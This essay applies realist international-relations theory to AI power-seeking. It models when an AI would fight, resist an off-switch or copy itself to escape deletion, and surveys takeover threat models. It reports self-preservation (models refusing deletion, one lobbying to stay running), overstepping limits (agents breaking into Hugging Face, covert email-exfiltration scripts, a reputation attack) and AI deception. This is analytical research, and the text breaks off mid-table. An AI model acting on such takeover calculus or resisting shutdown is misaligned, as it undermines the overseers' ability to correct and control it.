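Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered an AI that is indifferent to humans but cannot be confident of defeating them. He thought Omohundro's drives were less threatening in this case, because a doubtful chance of winning also reduces the AI's motive to fight. That motive depends on how much the AI expects to gain from cooperating, compared with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one.

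Suppose the AI values success at S, failure at F and cooperation at C, and its chance of success is p. The AI does better by attacking when p × S + (1 − p) × F is more than C, that is, when p is above (C − F) / (S − F). The figures below are invented.

| Case | Success | Cooperation | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra resource is worth the same to the AI, and cooperation gives it 1 percent of them | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
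| The same AI, but cooperation gives it 20 percent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| One percent of resources nearly satisfies the AI | 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| As in the first row, but a failed attack leaves the AI no worse off | 100 | 1 | 1 | any chance at all |

Norland's bid for hegemony had the same structure, and there too the answer ranged from almost never to almost always, depending on the numbers. Shulman's proposals follow from this calculation. If we cannot make AI systems that are reliably safe, we could still make ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, or credibly commit to giving them more if they cooperate.

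In realist terms, Shulman's AI is a greedy state, since it would take what humans have even if it felt safe. In the deterrence model, concessions encourage such a state. Concessions can still work with the AI if it wants only a limited amount, or if the offer is better than what it expects to get by fighting. But cooperation may not last. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect agents to trade only as long as trade gets them more than force would, and Bostrom warns that an agent which had behaved well could turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Mearsheimer's great powers similarly wait for a better moment.

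### Did one literature borrow from the other?

Although the arguments are similar, the early texts on AI show no sign of drawing on realism. In the 2008 talk that set out the drives, Omohundro draws on evolution and the economics of John von Neumann and Robert Aumann, and he names no theorist of international politics. Most of the 22 entries in the reference list of *The Superintelligent Will* are by philosophers and writers on AI, and none is a work of international relations. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the period as one in which writers on AI risk turned from speculation to decision theory and treated AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The arguments may look alike because Waltz also drew on economics.

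Cold War strategy did have some influence on the argument about AI. In early 2009, Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), carried a summary of what might happen if several self-improving systems came into conflict. Each would make itself so complicated that its rivals had to waste resources trying to understand it. The summary called this "Mutually Assured Distraction", a play on mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Since the contest would waste everyone's resources, everyone would have a reason to make peace. Weaker systems might also be able to live beside stronger ones because some problems are easier to set than to solve, which in Jervis's terms would give the defense the advantage. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can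 take longer than anyone could wait.

Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* brought the argument from threat fully into the literature on AI. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz on war as a contest of wills and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn on deterrence, and note that writers on AI safety had made little use of such work. They argue that militarization is itself a convergent instrumental goal. By militarization they mean building the means to kill an opponent or change his will without negotiating, and adopting a strategy for using them.

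According to the argument about power-seeking AI, an AI would have to fear its creators, who can switch it off; states; other teams building AI; other AIs; and rivals that do not exist yet, perhaps including aliens. These future rivals make it harder to separate seeking power because it is useful from seeking it because of a threat, since even a lone agent might arm against enemies it merely thinks possible. Mearsheimer's worst-case assumption likewise leads states to arm against possible enemies.

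In their account, how strongly an AI would militarize depends on how many rivals it has and how fast its abilities grow. If it improved too quickly for anyone to catch up, it might win with very little force. The fight could be more violent if its rivals were close behind. They calculate that if 1,000 teams were due to build general intelligence at random times within a year, the first two would succeed about eight hours apart, though they concede that most AI teams are not trying to build it.

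A benevolent AI would face the same pressure, because it would have to protect people from other AIs. Their historical example is Soviet communism, which set out to improve workers' lives and ended up in a nuclear arms race. They also argue that an AI that does not try to dominate the world will probably have little effect on it or lose to one that does. This resembles Rendall's view that competition favours states that act as if they wanted as much influence as possible.

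Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that military AI will arise almost inevitably when an AI tries to take over the world. That is plausible, but it depends largely on their assumption that the AI's goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole earth. Shulman's nearly satisfied AI would have little reason to fight for so much. Later writers have used international relations theory more directly, among them Dan Hendrycks in his textbook on AI safety and the philosopher Simon Goldstein in his work on conflict between humans and AI.

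### Realism about the race to build AI

Other writers apply realism to the states that build AI. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, written when Bostrom and others were calling for superintelligence that benefits all humanity, applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI and global hegemony. A reader could accept this argument and still think that AI systems themselves will not seek power.

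Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider whether the United States should race to build superintelligence. They say advocates of a race believe that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a leap in capability that undermined nuclear deterrence and was sudden, since other states could keep pace with gradual progress. Advocates also believe that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival, a view Katzke and Futerman call defensive realism.

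Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs make racing dangerous. A rival that shared them would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. If the project did succeed, the state could lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat the world's strongest armies. Whoever kept control would gain enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody races, and will race only if it expects others to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, and recommend an agreement with inspections.

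Their result depends on choosing defensive realism. A state of the kind Mearsheimer describes might see superintelligence as its chance of hegemony and race whatever its rivals promised, like Norland in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could reply that winning the race is worth much less if the winner may lose control of the superintelligence, so even a state seeking hegemony should hold back. How much less depends on how likely that loss of control is, and they take no position on this. Judging the likelihood means weighing Omohundro's argument against Thorstad's objections.

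## Would AI agents be in the position of states?

Omohundro's chess robot would seek resources even on an empty planet, so his argument says little about how AI agents would behave among rivals. Dan Hendrycks makes the fullest case that such agents could end up competing for power as states do, in his textbook on AI safety. He takes the structural realists' explanation of why states compete and asks whether similar surroundings could press on AI agents. He relies on five conditions:

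- Nobody protects the agent, so it is in a condition of self-help.
- It tries to preserve itself.
- Others can harm or destroy it, for example by hacking it.
- It is rational and gives reasonable weight to the future.
- It is uncertain what other agents intend.

These are close to Mearsheimer's five assumptions. Hendrycks thinks that where they all hold, an AI would have reason to build up its strength or weaken other agents, whatever its goals. He grants that they may not always hold, and he distinguishes seeking power from seeking dominance.

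### Owners, laws and police

Today's AI systems operate under a hierarchy. A company owns the model and can switch it off, and the company is subject to a state with courts and police. When an AI system causes harm, people can be held legally responsible. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists a California rule, in force since January 2026, that bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

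The owners of AI agents can also be found in practice. In the autumn of 2026, volunteer researchers noticed AI agents trying to get around a Chinese map service's anti-bot protections to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Tencent, whose cloud platform the agents ran on, later confirmed that they came from tests of other companies' models.

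Supervision can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. But a country where crimes occur still has a government, and a company that notices a problem late can still act on it. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classes breaking into other systems and breaking out of test environments as having happened, and full escape as still hypothetical.

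However, the hierarchy above an AI differs from the one above a citizen. The law protects a model from strangers as the company's property, but the company may delete it whenever it likes. If an AI wanted to survive, the authority that protected it from everyone else would also be the main threat to it. Hobbes faced a version of this problem, and he thought a subject could resist a sovereign who came to kill him, because nobody can give up the right to defend his own life.

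So an AI might have a motive to resist even without anarchy, and Hendrycks's first condition may be stricter than it needs to be. But the resistance would look more like a revolt than an arms race. Norland can build tanks openly because Merrow has no authority to stop it, whereas an AI that gathered weapons or money would have to hide this from an owner who can read its files.

### Four ways to lose protection

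Hendrycks describes four situations in which an AI might have no authority to turn to.

1. It operates outside the control of any company or government, has no rights, and has to look after itself.
2. It works for criminals, so asking the authorities for help could get it destroyed.
3. The institutions around it become unstable. A competitor might destroy the company that runs it, or a war or pandemic might weaken the state. The AI might then break out of its servers and spread across the internet.
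4. It advises political leaders or helps run an army, and seeks power for the reasons states do.

The fourth situation is the easiest to imagine, but it doesn't require the AI to want anything for itself. A general who asks for more tanks is serving a state under anarchy, and an AI in his place would be doing the same. This is again realism about states, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies to their competition over AI. An AI used by criminals is similar, since the gang must rely on self-help and the AI is its tool. A bankrupt company's AI would normally pass to its creditors under a court's supervision, so the third situation requires public order to collapse, not just a firm.

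An AI outside anyone's control fits the analogy with states best. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent by four properties: it acts without human oversight, pays its own costs, can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adapts when circumstances change. No agent had all four when they wrote in April 2026, and they saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They still consider such agents a near-term possibility. Some developers might release one as an experiment, and others might want income that no platform could cut off.

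Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the agent's overall goal, and give long-term survival as a typical example. A developer could therefore meet Hendrycks's condition of self-preservation by choosing that goal, even without instrumental convergence.

Even then, the agent would be less like a great power than a pirate ship, which no state protects and any navy may attack. It would face far stronger governments with a common interest in stopping it. Mearsheimer's theory is about great powers, and under it a weak actor in this position would have more reason to hide than to seek hegemony. The agent's position would improve if governments could not find it or would not cooperate. Qu and colleagues expect ordinary regulation to work badly on an agent that can move between countries, and suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power.

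Identification is already a weak point because, as Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh observe in work cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), there is no system for registering and identifying AI agents. They describe making agents accountable either by tying each one to a legally responsible human or by making it a legal person with assets that a court can seize. Qu and colleagues see a use for a limited version of this legal status, but they warn that people could use it to dodge blame, so they would keep those who benefit from an agent liable too.

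Neither method would give an agent much protection, because both are designed to protect people from it. By realist reasoning, an agent that could go to court on its own behalf would have less need for self-help, but lawmakers have shown little interest in allowing this. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, described in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, would deny AI systems legal personhood and stop them from owning property or managing bank accounts.

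### What would an AI have to preserve?

Realists disagree about exactly what counts as a state's survival, but the concept is much clearer for states than for AI systems. A developer can pause an AI system for a year and restart it, run a thousand copies at once, or retrain it until it behaves quite differently. The closest parallel to pausing among states may be Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and was re-established in 1918.

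Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's idea of what it is affects what it protects. They trained separate versions of five openly available language models, each version on one of five answers to the question of what "I" refers to. They used 1,200 short, purely descriptive exchanges per answer and removed anything that expressed a preference or an intention. They then told each version that a maintainer proposed to end one thing about it and asked whether it approved.

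| What the model learned that it is | The proposed change | Rise in the share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights, the numbers that training produced | Delete every copy of them | 45 points |
| The process now running | Stop it and start a new one | 52 points |
| Its family of models | Retire the whole series | 27 points |
| Its goal | Replace the goal | 8 points |
| Its preferences | Replace the preferences | 24 points |

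In 14 of the 20 cases where the change affected something a model had not learned to identify with, the model refused less often than before. For example, a model that had learned to identify with its model family became more willing to let the maintainer delete its own weights.

Untrained models almost never described an identical copy running elsewhere as themselves, but those that identified with their weights did so 70 percent of the time. These models accepted being shut down and deleted in 74 percent of cases if an identical copy took over the work, and in 18 percent if the replacement was unrelated. In 53 percent of cases, they also approved making a copy of themselves that served no purpose, compared with 15 percent for the untrained models.

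The models chose between labelled options in a written scenario, so we can't tell how hard they would work to protect anything. But the experiment does undermine the idea that self-preservation is a single goal that any agent would have. Suppose an owner wants to shut down one of ten identical agents. If that agent identifies with its weights, it loses nothing and may cooperate, but if it identifies with its running process, it loses everything. If the agents identify with their goal, an attempt to change that goal in all ten threatens every one of them, even if none is deleted.

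Copying also makes survival easier for an AI agent than for a state, which must protect the one territory it has. If an agent has ten copies in different places, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that only wanted to exist might therefore be content with a few backups, but one that needed to keep acting on the world would also need computers to run on, which other people own.

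Hendrycks also argues that agents that preserve themselves will become more common as the others disappear. Rendall objected to the same reasoning about states because so few of them die. The objection is weaker for AI systems, which people copy and delete all the time. At present, though, people do most of the selecting, and they can select for docility. Farmers have bred cattle that are easy to lead by keeping the calm ones for thousands of years. Selection would favour agents that are hard to get rid of mainly where the agents had already escaped human control or their owners failed to notice what they were selecting for.

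### Harm and planning ahead

The condition that others can do harm is easy to meet. Owners can delete AI systems, hackers can damage them, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into a well-defended company. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert regards the skill involved as significant, but says that a failure of containment is not evidence that an AI chose to escape. The realist argument depends only on the skill, because Norland fears Merrow's tanks whatever Merrow intends.

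Whether AI agents plan far enough ahead is less certain. Hendrycks says that developers often give them long-term goals and often design them to be rational. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on when an AI would seek power, breaks these conditions into more specific requirements. An agent has to be able to plan, its plans have to drive what it does, and it has to stick to them. It also has to consider seeking power as an option, care about results in the world, and care about them for long enough to get power and use it. Carlsmith thinks that existing agents meet many of these requirements and companies are trying to build agents that meet most of them.

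He is less sure that AI agents would have long time horizons. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stealing computing power, but it has no time to do so. Some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, require a longer view, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the indefinite future. Hendrycks similarly argues that a household robot sent out for milk would lose time by getting rich first. Realists can assume that a state plans for decades because it expects to exist that long, but many AI agents finish their work within hours.

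### Are an AI's intentions easier to read than a state's?

Rosato doubted that states could read one another's intentions, but a developer has much better access to an AI model than one government has to another. It can inspect every number in the model, read the reasoning the model writes down, and test its behaviour in thousands of invented situations. A developer can also freeze a model so that it is the same next year, whereas a state's government can change.

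A developer can have access to an AI agent and still not understand its behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI had the scripts, the model and the training records, but according to Hindustan Times, it said it was uncertain of the cause, which it thought might lie in training meant to make its models resist manipulation.

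Outsiders have even less evidence of what an agent wants. Analysts who track hackers and spies usually infer a person's motives from ideology, money or national loyalty, and an AI agent may have none of these. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. This makes sense as a means to its goal, but few analysts would have predicted it from what they know about people.

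Asking the agent about its aims is not much help. The researchers who found the agents looking for the zoo entrance let a reporter question the agents, which replied that they were trying to answer users' questions accurately. That was probably true, but Norland gets the same kind of evidence from Merrow's ambassador. An agent may also behave better when it knows it is being watched, and the researchers saw signs that these agents knew.

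An AI's intentions are therefore probably easier to read than a state's for the company that built it, but harder for everyone else. Hendrycks's condition concerns agents facing one another, and two agents from rival companies would lack inside access to each other unless both companies opened their models to inspection.

### Hendrycks's remedies, and a different "neorealism"

Hendrycks proposes changing these conditions. Research on transparency could let AI systems verify one another's intentions, and research on control could let them make credible promises not to attack. Better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would shift the offence-defence balance toward defence, giving agents that still wanted power less reason to seek dominance.

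In this passage he does not discuss how an owner could make an AI agent break its promises. Suppose two companies' agents sincerely agree not to attack each other's servers. If each agent obeys its owner, either company can later order or retrain its agent to break the agreement. Obedience makes an agent safer for its owner but makes the agent's promises less reliable. Shared defences avoid this problem, because a patched server is harder to break into no matter who gives the orders.

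The LessWrong post *AI Neorealism* touches on the same difficulty in its list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Under "Security Dilemma", it describes a case in which new weapons favour attack and AI systems cannot make credible commitments to each other, partly because they accept correction from their owners. Militaries that relied on AI might then strike first.

The post uses "neorealism" to mean an approach to planning AI safety research, not Waltz's theory. Under this approach, researchers should assume that if several possible systems would do equally well in training, they may get the one that behaves most dangerously. They should also judge a plan by whether enough AI decision-makers would prefer it, given what those people actually want. "Realist" here means not counting on lucky accidents in training or unlikely political victories. The assumption about training resembles Mearsheimer's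 worst-case rule, but it concerns what a training process might produce, not what a rival state might do.

### Would anyone balance against an AI?

Defensive realists would say that an AI seeking dominance should expect resistance from people and from other AI systems whose plans it would disrupt. Hendrycks agrees that a group of agents might cooperate to stop any one that sought too much power. He adds that as one AI becomes more intelligent, its rivals will too, so gaining power may not get easier.

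Carlsmith explains why many writers on AI have paid little attention to this. He compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, and asks how much the AI values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how bad failure would be. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she likes her job, whether she minds lying, and what would happen if she got caught.

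We can add her scruples to Shulman's calculation. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and carrying on with its work at 60. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Now suppose it can succeed only by deceiving people. If it dislikes this enough to take 20 off the value of success, it needs a chance above 75 percent. If it takes 45 off, success is worth 55, which is less than the 60 it gets from carrying on with its work, so it will never try.

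Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for AI takeover avoids these obstacles by assuming an AI so far ahead of everyone that it can take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI is almost certain to succeed, so it does not need to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route to power that avoids whatever it dislikes. Even a slight preference for ruling the world would then be enough. He thinks such an AI is worryingly plausible if capabilities grow very fast, but far from certain, because the first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AI systems.

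Balancing matters because it lowers the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds. The AI that dislikes deception a little will try if it has a 90 percent chance against humans alone, but it will keep working if other AI systems guard the servers and cut that chance to 50 percent.

The value of the alternative matters just as much. If the law gave the AI no way to get any of what it wanted, so that carrying on was worth only 30, it would need only a 38 percent chance of success. A ban on AI property like the one proposed in Ohio could have this effect on an agent that wanted resources, although it would also deny the agent money it could use in a takeover.

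The reply to the balancing argument is that the guards may not be independent. When Norland seized a province, Sund joined Merrow because Sund had interests of its own. If the AI systems guarding the servers are copies of the one they are guarding against, they may share its goals. Suppose each of five guards has a 10 percent chance of being unreliable. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are unreliable is 1 in 100,000. If the five are copies of one model, they are likely to fail together, so the chance is close to 10 percent. Carlsmith expects the chance for AI systems from different companies to fall somewhere in between, because companies train them in similar ways.

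Copies might not cooperate, since each could want power for itself. Carlsmith compares this to cloning a selfish psychopath. But the defence could fail without a conspiracy if the guards each stopped following instructions at about the same time. He is therefore fairly hopeful that people can avoid a world where one AI can defeat everybody else, but much less hopeful that they can avoid one where human control depends on many powerful AI systems choosing not to take it away.

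This challenges defensive realism more strongly than Qin's conquest of its rivals did. Those rivals quarrelled, but each at least wanted to survive Qin. Humans who rely on AI to balance against AI depend on allies whose interests they don't yet know how to check.

### Could training give AI systems different aims?

A constructivist would object that Hendrycks treats an AI's desire to survive as given. Wendt accepted that states already want to survive when they first meet, but an AI system may not want even that before people train it. Developers train language models on large amounts of human writing, then train them further to act as a particular kind of assistant. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid them to pursue self-preservation or gather resources as ends in themselves.

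There is good evidence that training of this kind affects what models protect. Hao and Ho's results support this, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes another case, a model trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. When it acted as a university help desk during a change of systems, it repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running, although the user had asked only for a short note. It did not refuse the work or lie. Different models also behave differently in the same position, as they did in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

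On this evidence, Wendt's argument may fit AI systems better than states, because training on 1,200 short exchanges can change a model's identity and no government can change its neighbour's that way. There is less evidence that AI systems will come to see humans as friends or enemies depending on how people treat them. Both experiments changed the models through deliberate training, and neither tested how a model responds to a long history of good or bad treatment.

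A realist can reply that training changes what an AI protects but not how useful power is for protecting it. Hao and Ho's models defended different things, but each became more likely to defend whatever it had learned to identify with. A model that cares about its family and one that cares about its goal would both find money and computing power useful. The same problem arises when friendly states keep armies, but Norway has no reason to arm against Sweden, and a model trained to be indifferent to its own shutdown similarly has much less to protect.

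The realist's other reply is that competition can erode good training. Qu and colleagues think an agent that has to support itself financially may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, and may gradually turn to them. They expect training in legal and ethical limits to reduce this risk but not remove it. Waltz thought competition put similar pressure on states.

That pressure exists only where agents have to earn the money that keeps them running. A company can keep a model running at a loss, and can replace it if it starts sending spam. But competing companies might prefer agents that bring in more money and not look closely at how they earn it. The pressure would then reach the AI through its owner, and hierarchy alone would not prevent this.

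## Would humans and AI systems face a security dilemma?

Competition for power does not have to end in fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without going to war directly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a theory that political scientists apply to wars between states to explain when a conflict between humans and AI systems would become violent.

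Goldstein places his analysis in the realist tradition because he looks for causes in the relative power of humans and AI systems and ignores the motives of particular leaders. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human labour across much of the economy. He assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. He also assumes both sides act rationally.

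### Why not make a deal?

Goldstein relies on the bargaining model of war from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on a division without fighting. Fearon thought a theory of war has to explain why they fight instead.

Suppose Norland and Merrow dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, but the war destroys 20 percent of its value. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each. Each should prefer any deal that gives it more than 0.4, so both should prefer any split that gives Norland between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting.

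More generally, if Norland's chance of winning is p and war would destroy a share d of the territory, both sides prefer a deal to war when Norland's share is more than p × (1 − d) and less than 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d). The gap between these limits is always d, so the more a war would destroy, the wider the range of deals both sides would prefer to it.

This limits how much anarchy can explain. No police force can stop Norland from attacking, but that gives it no reason to attack if it can get more from a deal. Fearon makes the same objection to the security dilemma. Norland's tanks may make Merrow less safe, but that doesn't explain why the two cannot find an agreement that both prefer to war.

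The model assumes that the two sides can divide what they want. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon thinks governments can usually get around this problem by offering money or a concession on something else. If they can't, they could draw lots, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

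### Disagreeing about who would win

Norland and Merrow may fail to reach a deal if both are too confident of winning. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from war, and they cannot both get that much from a territory worth 1. If each puts its chance at 60 percent, each expects 0.48, so an even split still satisfies both.

Fearon points out that states with different estimates of their relative strength could compare what they know and correct those estimates. They will fail to do so only if each has a reason to hide or exaggerate something. His example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russia's leaders refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so. Explaining their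 war plans might have been more convincing, but it would have made the plans less likely to work.

An AI could be in Japan's position if it found a flaw in the software that runs a country's power grid. If it kept the flaw secret, humans would underestimate the AI, and if it revealed the flaw, they would repair it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too good at finding and exploiting such flaws to release publicly.

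Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to estimate. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war between humans and AI systems before. Germs that kill people would not harm software, which may have weaknesses that people lack. He suggests developing better tests of militarily useful abilities and running war games that involve AI systems.

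These difficulties make the outcome hard to predict, but both sides might still reach the same uncertain estimate. Goldstein recognises this and adds reasons their estimates could differ. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from humans, both sides would bluff, and many people may go on thinking of AI as a docile tool. If humans are certain they would win, they will not accept less than 0.8. An AI that puts its own chance at only 30 percent still wants 0.24, and since the two demands add up to more than 1, there is no deal.

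By Fearon's strict standard, two rational sides with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Overconfidence and different ways of analysing evidence are therefore failures of rationality. They are still plausible causes of war, but Goldstein assumed that both sides are rational, and only his point about bluffing fits that assumption.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if they expect those odds to change. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep growing stronger because developers can improve them fairly predictably with more data and computing power. He adds that some abilities may appear suddenly and that AI systems may speed up their own development.

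In this example, which uses invented numbers, humans and an AI have a pot worth 1 to divide today and another worth 5 to divide later. War destroys 20 percent of whatever they fight over, and whoever wins a war today takes both pots. Humans would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance later.

If humans fight today, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 6, or 3.36. If they make peace, they can get at most the whole first pot today, which is worth 1. By fighting later, the AI could expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of the second pot. It will not settle for less, so humans can keep at most 44 percent, which is worth 2.2. The best possible peace is therefore worth 3.2 to humans, less than the 3.36 they can expect from fighting today, so they do better to attack.

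Both sides would prefer a different bargain. If the AI gave humans 60 percent of the second pot, humans would get 4 in total and the AI would get 2, which is more than the 1.44 it could expect from a war today. The AI therefore has good reason to promise this split. But keeping the promise would mean accepting 40 percent later, when it could expect 56 percent by fighting, so humans have no reason to believe it.

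| Humans' later chance of winning | Share that war destroys | War today is worth | Best possible peace is worth | Could a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 3.36 | 3.2 | No |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.36 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 40% | 2.52 | 3.9 | Yes |

If humans' chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the AI can expect at most 40 percent of the second pot by fighting. Humans could then keep up to 60 percent, so the best peace is worth 4 to them and a deal is possible. A more destructive war also makes a deal possible, even when the shift in power is large.

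These figures for peace are the most that humans could get. In Fearon's own version, the growing state sets the terms once it is strong and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. On those terms, humans in the second row would keep 40 percent of the second pot and get 3 in total, so they would attack after all. To prefer peace, they would have to expect to keep at least 47 percent.

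The speed at which power shifts also matters. Goldstein cites another paper by Fearon, which found that rational sides may still avoid war when power shifts gradually. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI systems' abilities. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps happen. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers, so steady progress shows up only when a model starts getting whole answers right.

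### When the thing traded is power

Some deals change the balance of power between the parties. Goldstein takes an example from Fearon, the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever holds the high ground has a military advantage, so neither side can safely trade it away for a promise.

An off-switch presents the same difficulty. Suppose humans and an AI have even chances of winning a war over a pot worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each can then expect 0.4 from fighting. The AI agrees to let humans install an off-switch in return for 0.6 of the pot. The switch cuts the AI's chance of winning to 10 percent. Humans could now expect 0.72 from fighting, so the AI can keep at most 0.28. An AI that foresees this does better to fight before it accepts the switch.

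A deal that lets an AI improve itself has the opposite effect. If humans allow the improvement in return for most of the pot, and the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, humans can then keep no more than 0.28 of the pot.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI. That may be too pessimistic. If the AI's chance of winning rises only from 50 to 60 percent, it can expect 0.48 from fighting, so humans could still keep up to 0.52, more than the 0.4 they would get from war today. Small steps can therefore work if humans can check that the AI stopped where it agreed to and expect to keep a reasonable share afterwards. Goldstein himself recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

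### Limits on a war

The American strategist Thomas Schelling thought that enemies who cannot trust each other still keep a war limited by relying on focal points. These are options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. If people are offered a prize for naming the same positive number without talking to one another, most say 1. In the Korean War, for example, the United States and China both kept the fighting inside Korea.

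Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. In his payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both go all out. If only one goes all out, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore limit the war if it thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the other will go all out.

Focal points such as sparing cities usually work because both sides have the same things to lose. A government that bombs its enemy's cities can expect the enemy to bomb its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or farmland, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. Humans might also be unable to attack a data centre without killing the people who live around it. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Borrowing an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, he also proposes publishing a list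 that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers that would be destroyed in return.

Goldstein lists missing focal points among his causes of war, but their absence mainly makes a war more destructive. In the bargaining model, that should make war less likely, because both sides would prefer a wider range of settlements to fighting. At even odds, if a war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, both sides do better with any split that gives each between 40 and 60 percent. If it would destroy 60 percent, the range widens to between 20 and 80 percent.

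Fearon also thinks a stag hunt is easy to solve among a few states that can talk to one another. Humans and AI systems could talk, and a model trained on human writing probably knows which limits people find natural. But an AI that knows people spare hospitals has no hospitals of its own to lose, so Goldstein's point about symmetry still holds.

### Real conflicts and mistaken fears

Two sides in a security dilemma may both want only safety, but in Goldstein's model the two sides have conflicting goals. Fearon similarly distinguishes security dilemma arguments, which rely on hidden or changeable motives, from his own examples of commitment problems, in which states understand each other perfectly and still cannot make a deal hold.

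Goldstein's description fits a misaligned AI. An AI that wants the world's computers for its own calculations resembles a greedy state, and humans who could read its goals would find their fear justified. Reassurance would not help, so humans would have to make war less attractive to the AI or peace more attractive.

An AI with harmless goals could be in a true security dilemma with people who mistrust it. Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply and wants only to keep the water flowing. Its engineers aren't sure of this, so they prepare to shut it down. The AI notices and copies itself to another server so that it can keep the water flowing if they do. The engineers see a system escaping their control and hurry to delete it. Each step is defensive, and the conflict would probably end if the engineers could read the AI's goals and the AI could trust them to act on what they found.

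An AI's wish to keep running can turn mistrust into a real conflict, though. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company has a strong incentive to replace even a slightly misaligned AI. A company that can have a system that shares 80 percent of its goals will not want to keep one that shares 40 percent. It would replace the old system even if it felt perfectly safe, so from that system's point of view, the company is the greedy state. The conflict disappears if the AI does not mind being replaced, and Hao and Ho's experiment suggests that training can affect whether it minds.

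### Would trade keep the peace?

Goldstein also suggests using trade to make peace more valuable, an idea he develops with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib and Goldstein begin with today's law, under which an AI is its owner's property and has no rights. They model this situation as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

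| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
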